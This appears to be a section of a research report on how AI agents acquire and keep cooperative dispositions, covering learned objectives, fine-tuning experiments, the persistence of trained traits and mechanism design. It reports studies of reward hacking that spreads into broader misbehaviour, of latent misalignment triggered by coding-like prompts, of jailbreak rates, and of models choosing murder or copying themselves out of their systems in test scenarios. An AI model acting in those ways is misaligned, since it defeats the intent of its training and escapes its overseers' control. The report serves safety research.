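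In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods without a world model, such as PPO. Many of the learners in the earlier cases fit that description, including the Possessor and the SRR and SRA agents. Sanyal's planner and LeCun's agent are different, because the objective the designer wrote directly affects each plan they choose.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish the objective used to train a network from any objective the trained network itself pursues. They imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Either would earn full reward in training, but in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a door-seeking agent would go to the doors and a red-seeking agent would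 go to the red objects.

The same can happen with help. If passing food always relieves the Partner's hunger during training, a Possessor may learn the goal of relieving hunger, only the goal of passing food, or a fixed response with no goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare systems without goals to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without trying to. They point out that once training ends, a network's actions no longer depend on the training objective.

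If two finished policies have the same network weights, it makes no difference whether the designer trained them with a social reward, a coupling or shared weights. The training objective still matters during training, because it affects which dispositions are likely to develop, and it matters again if training resumes.

### One training signal, several dispositions

Recent experiments on language models support the claim that a training signal does not determine what a model learns. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward.

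In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompt included a statement that the model always responds in Spanish, the trained model mostly wrote in capitals but not in Spanish. When the statement was about capitals instead, the model mostly learned Spanish. Without either statement, it learned both habits. The training answers were identical in all three cases. The usual explanation is that when a prompt already accounts for a behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

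Earlier training can have the same kind of effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a study of reward hacking during reinforcement learning in a production setting. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as intended. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Models that learned to hack also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, this wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the reward was unchanged.

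The Anthropic researchers suggest that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with being generally bad, and that giving them permission to hack breaks that association. By analogy, the same social reward might teach an agent to care about its partner or to please its supervisor, depending on how the agent already understands the task. The analogy is speculative for the small agents in the earlier cases, which start from random weights and have no prior associations.

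Reframing also has limits, because it can make a bad disposition conditional on the prompt without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that presented the false answers as intended. When the model had written those answers itself, it behaved well afterward with no prompt or a different one. With the original prompt, it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a version trained on another model's answers.

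### Whether trained-in traits last

Suppose a designer removes the social term and trains an agent further on its own payoff. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, let the agent cooperate with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only adjustable number. Each update changes θ by −αp(1 − p), where α is the learning rate. If the agent starts at θ₀, the number of updates before it cooperates only half the time is approximately

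(e^θ₀ − e^(−θ₀) + 2θ₀)/α.

With α = 0.1, an agent that starts at p = 0.9 reaches that point after about 133 updates, and one that starts at p = 0.99 after about 1,080. The formula depends only on the starting point and the learning rate, so it makes no difference whether the agent learned to cooperate through a social preference or through summed returns and shared weights. A short test can miss the eightfold difference in how long cooperation lasts, because even the agent that starts at p = 0.9 has a 35% chance of cooperating for ten rounds in a row.

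Larger networks can have more hidden differences than this, because two that behave the same way may respond differently to the same further training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two training recipes can look equivalent when a language model acquires a capability but give substantially different results after later fine-tuning. This finding is about capabilities rather than values.

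De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, started from two versions of a 32-billion-parameter language model that Li and colleagues had trained to behave less selfishly, using a philosophy of impermanence. One had only been fine-tuned, while the other had first been trained on documents about the philosophy. They tested this disposition by measuring how often each model chose murder or tried to copy itself out of its system in fictional scenarios.

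De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both models on harmless general questions, with answers from the original model. At its worst point, the model with only fine-tuning had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the other. Scores on a science test recovered during the same training, so someone who checked only the models' abilities would have missed the loss. The researchers ran each case once and treat the figures as evidence of the direction of the effect, not as precise estimates.

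One of their side results bears more directly on where a trait is located. They instilled the disposition either by changing all the model's weights or by training a small set of added ones, and the two versions survived later training about equally well. The result is only suggestive, but it doesn't support the idea that a trait lasts longer because it is spread through the whole network.

The timing of training has had more effect, although the evidence is mixed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared models that encountered their intended values from the start of training with models that encountered them later. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened all the models' values, but the early models still showed them more strongly. Starting early gave no clear protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The jailbreak success rate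 rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% after the chemistry training, but returned to about 2% when the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports greater stability. Its models mostly kept the same level of alignment through additional harmless training, though the researchers limit this finding to their setup. Together, the two results suggest that the effect of "harmless" training depends on its content.

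Unwanted dispositions can persist as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misbehave in general, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. Its misbehaviour on standard questions almost disappeared, but the rate was ten times higher when a prompt resembled the coding task, though still only 0.41%. In another experiment, they mixed the two kinds of data from the start, with insecure code making up 20% of the mix. The model misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of standard answers but in 22.3% of answers to prompts that resembled coding. A prosocial disposition might likewise appear mainly in situations that resemble its training, which would be hard to notice in tests built from the same situations.

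It is less clear what happens when the further training is reinforcement learning for some other goal, which is the case closest to the agents in this debate. De la Fuente and Conmy leave this question for future work, and Anthropic acknowledges, in a report on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic settings can make models more robustly aligned, which is some evidence that dispositions come partly from what designers reward.

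### What incentives cannot reach

If reciprocity is fragile and social preferences can be gamed, a designer might leave the agents selfish and change the rules around them. Economists call this mechanism design. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a large enough fine for defection makes cooperation in each player's own interest. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove that under certain conditions no such rules achieve the best total outcome.

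In one example, two firms' AI agents develop software together. A contract can forbid an agent to contribute nothing, but it cannot enforce high effort because nobody can verify whether effort is high or low. If high effort lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, the agents are back in the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report.

The theorem generalizes this. A contract sorts the possible situations into groups, and Huang and colleagues assume that it produces the same game in every situation within a group. A contract can fail when no single combination of actions is best throughout a group. They also assume that, under every available contract, there is some chance of a situation in which none of the best combinations is an equilibrium for selfish agents. Expected welfare is then below its maximum under every contract. Since there are finitely many situations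 and actions, the loss can take only finitely many values, so better contracts cannot shrink it towards zero.

The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, because that assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. It fails if contracts can distinguish every relevant situation, or if they can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. Huang and colleagues accept this but consider such contracts unrealistic. The theorem is therefore best read as an account of what is lost when contracts are incomplete. That contracts in a given setting are incomplete in this way has to be shown separately.

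Prosocial agents can close the gap. In the model, agent i maximises

uᵢ + λW,

where uᵢ is its own payoff and W is everyone's total. With two agents this is a social preference with w = λ/(1 + λ), so cooperation in the running example requires λ above 1. When λ is large enough, the best combination of actions becomes an equilibrium. The agents have to recognise which situation they are in, even though the contract cannot use that information.

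The agents also have to be in a social dilemma as Huang and colleagues define it, where switching one agent from defection to cooperation always raises the total payoff. The low-risk stag hunt does not qualify, because an agent that hunts alone lowers the total from 2 to −1. Two fully prosocial agents could therefore remain stuck foraging. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that altruism can reduce total welfare in some congestion games, where agents compete for shared routes and no action is cooperative in itself.

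The idea was tested on five language models. The prisoner's dilemma in the table includes a hidden choice of effort. The figures are average scores for total welfare, where 100 is the best possible.

| Instruction to the models | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

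The top and bottom rows fit the theory. Enforced contracts helped the selfish models, but they still trailed the prosocial ones by 61 points. In a version without hidden effort, the gap fell to 16 points and was no longer statistically clear. Results were similar in a simulated fishery, where selfish agents tried to exceed the agreed catch in 28% of rounds even though the program enforced the limit.

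The models in the bottom row were instructed to maximise the group's total, which is also what the score measures. Their result therefore mainly shows that they followed the instruction, and it does not show that training can produce a lasting prosocial disposition.

The middle row is harder to reconcile with the model. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from each model's choices in the simpler games without contracts, and for four of the five it was indistinguishable from zero. But with an enforced contract, those four scored between 80 and 96 in the game with hidden effort, far above the models instructed to be selfish. An unenforced agreement worked just as well. A single fixed λ does not describe this behaviour. Discussing an agreement may change how a model understands the task, much as reframing did in the Anthropic study.

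Prosocial agents also need protection from agents that defect. Huang and colleagues found that one defecting agent can cause a shared resource to collapse while doing well itself. They suggest that agents could examine each other's code before cooperating. This would work for a social weight written in the program or an instruction in a prompt, provided nobody changes it afterwards, but not for a disposition in a network's weights, which current methods cannot read directly.

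### Which questions depend on the label

Under the criterion proposed earlier, cooperation is architectural only if others' welfare is not part of what the agent trains or plans to improve. This matters for safety because such a design has no welfare signal for the agent to game, but it also gives the agent no motive to help someone who cannot return the favour. Both conclusions are more reliable for a planner that calculates its objective at every step than for a trained policy, which may have learned something else.

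Most other questions require more specific information:

| Safety question | What a designer would need to know |
|---|---|
| Can the agent satisfy its objective without helping anyone? | What the signal measures, and whether the agent's actions can alter the measurement |
| Will the behaviour survive a change of partners? | Whether it depends on retaliation, on similarity or on neither |
| Will it survive further training? | When and how the agent acquired it, and what the later training reinforces |
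| Who can remove or corrupt it? | Who can edit the objective, the weights and the prompt, and whether the agent can |
| Can selfish agents exploit it? | Whether the agent stops cooperating with those who defect |

Two designs with the same label can differ on every row of the table. Yoshida and Man's coupling counts as an objective whether the Possessor receives the Partner's true energy or decodes the Partner's expression, but a mask would work only if the Possessor relies on the expression. LOLA and a network too small to learn to aim both leave others' welfare out of the objective, but further training may preserve LOLA's cooperation and destroy the small network's.
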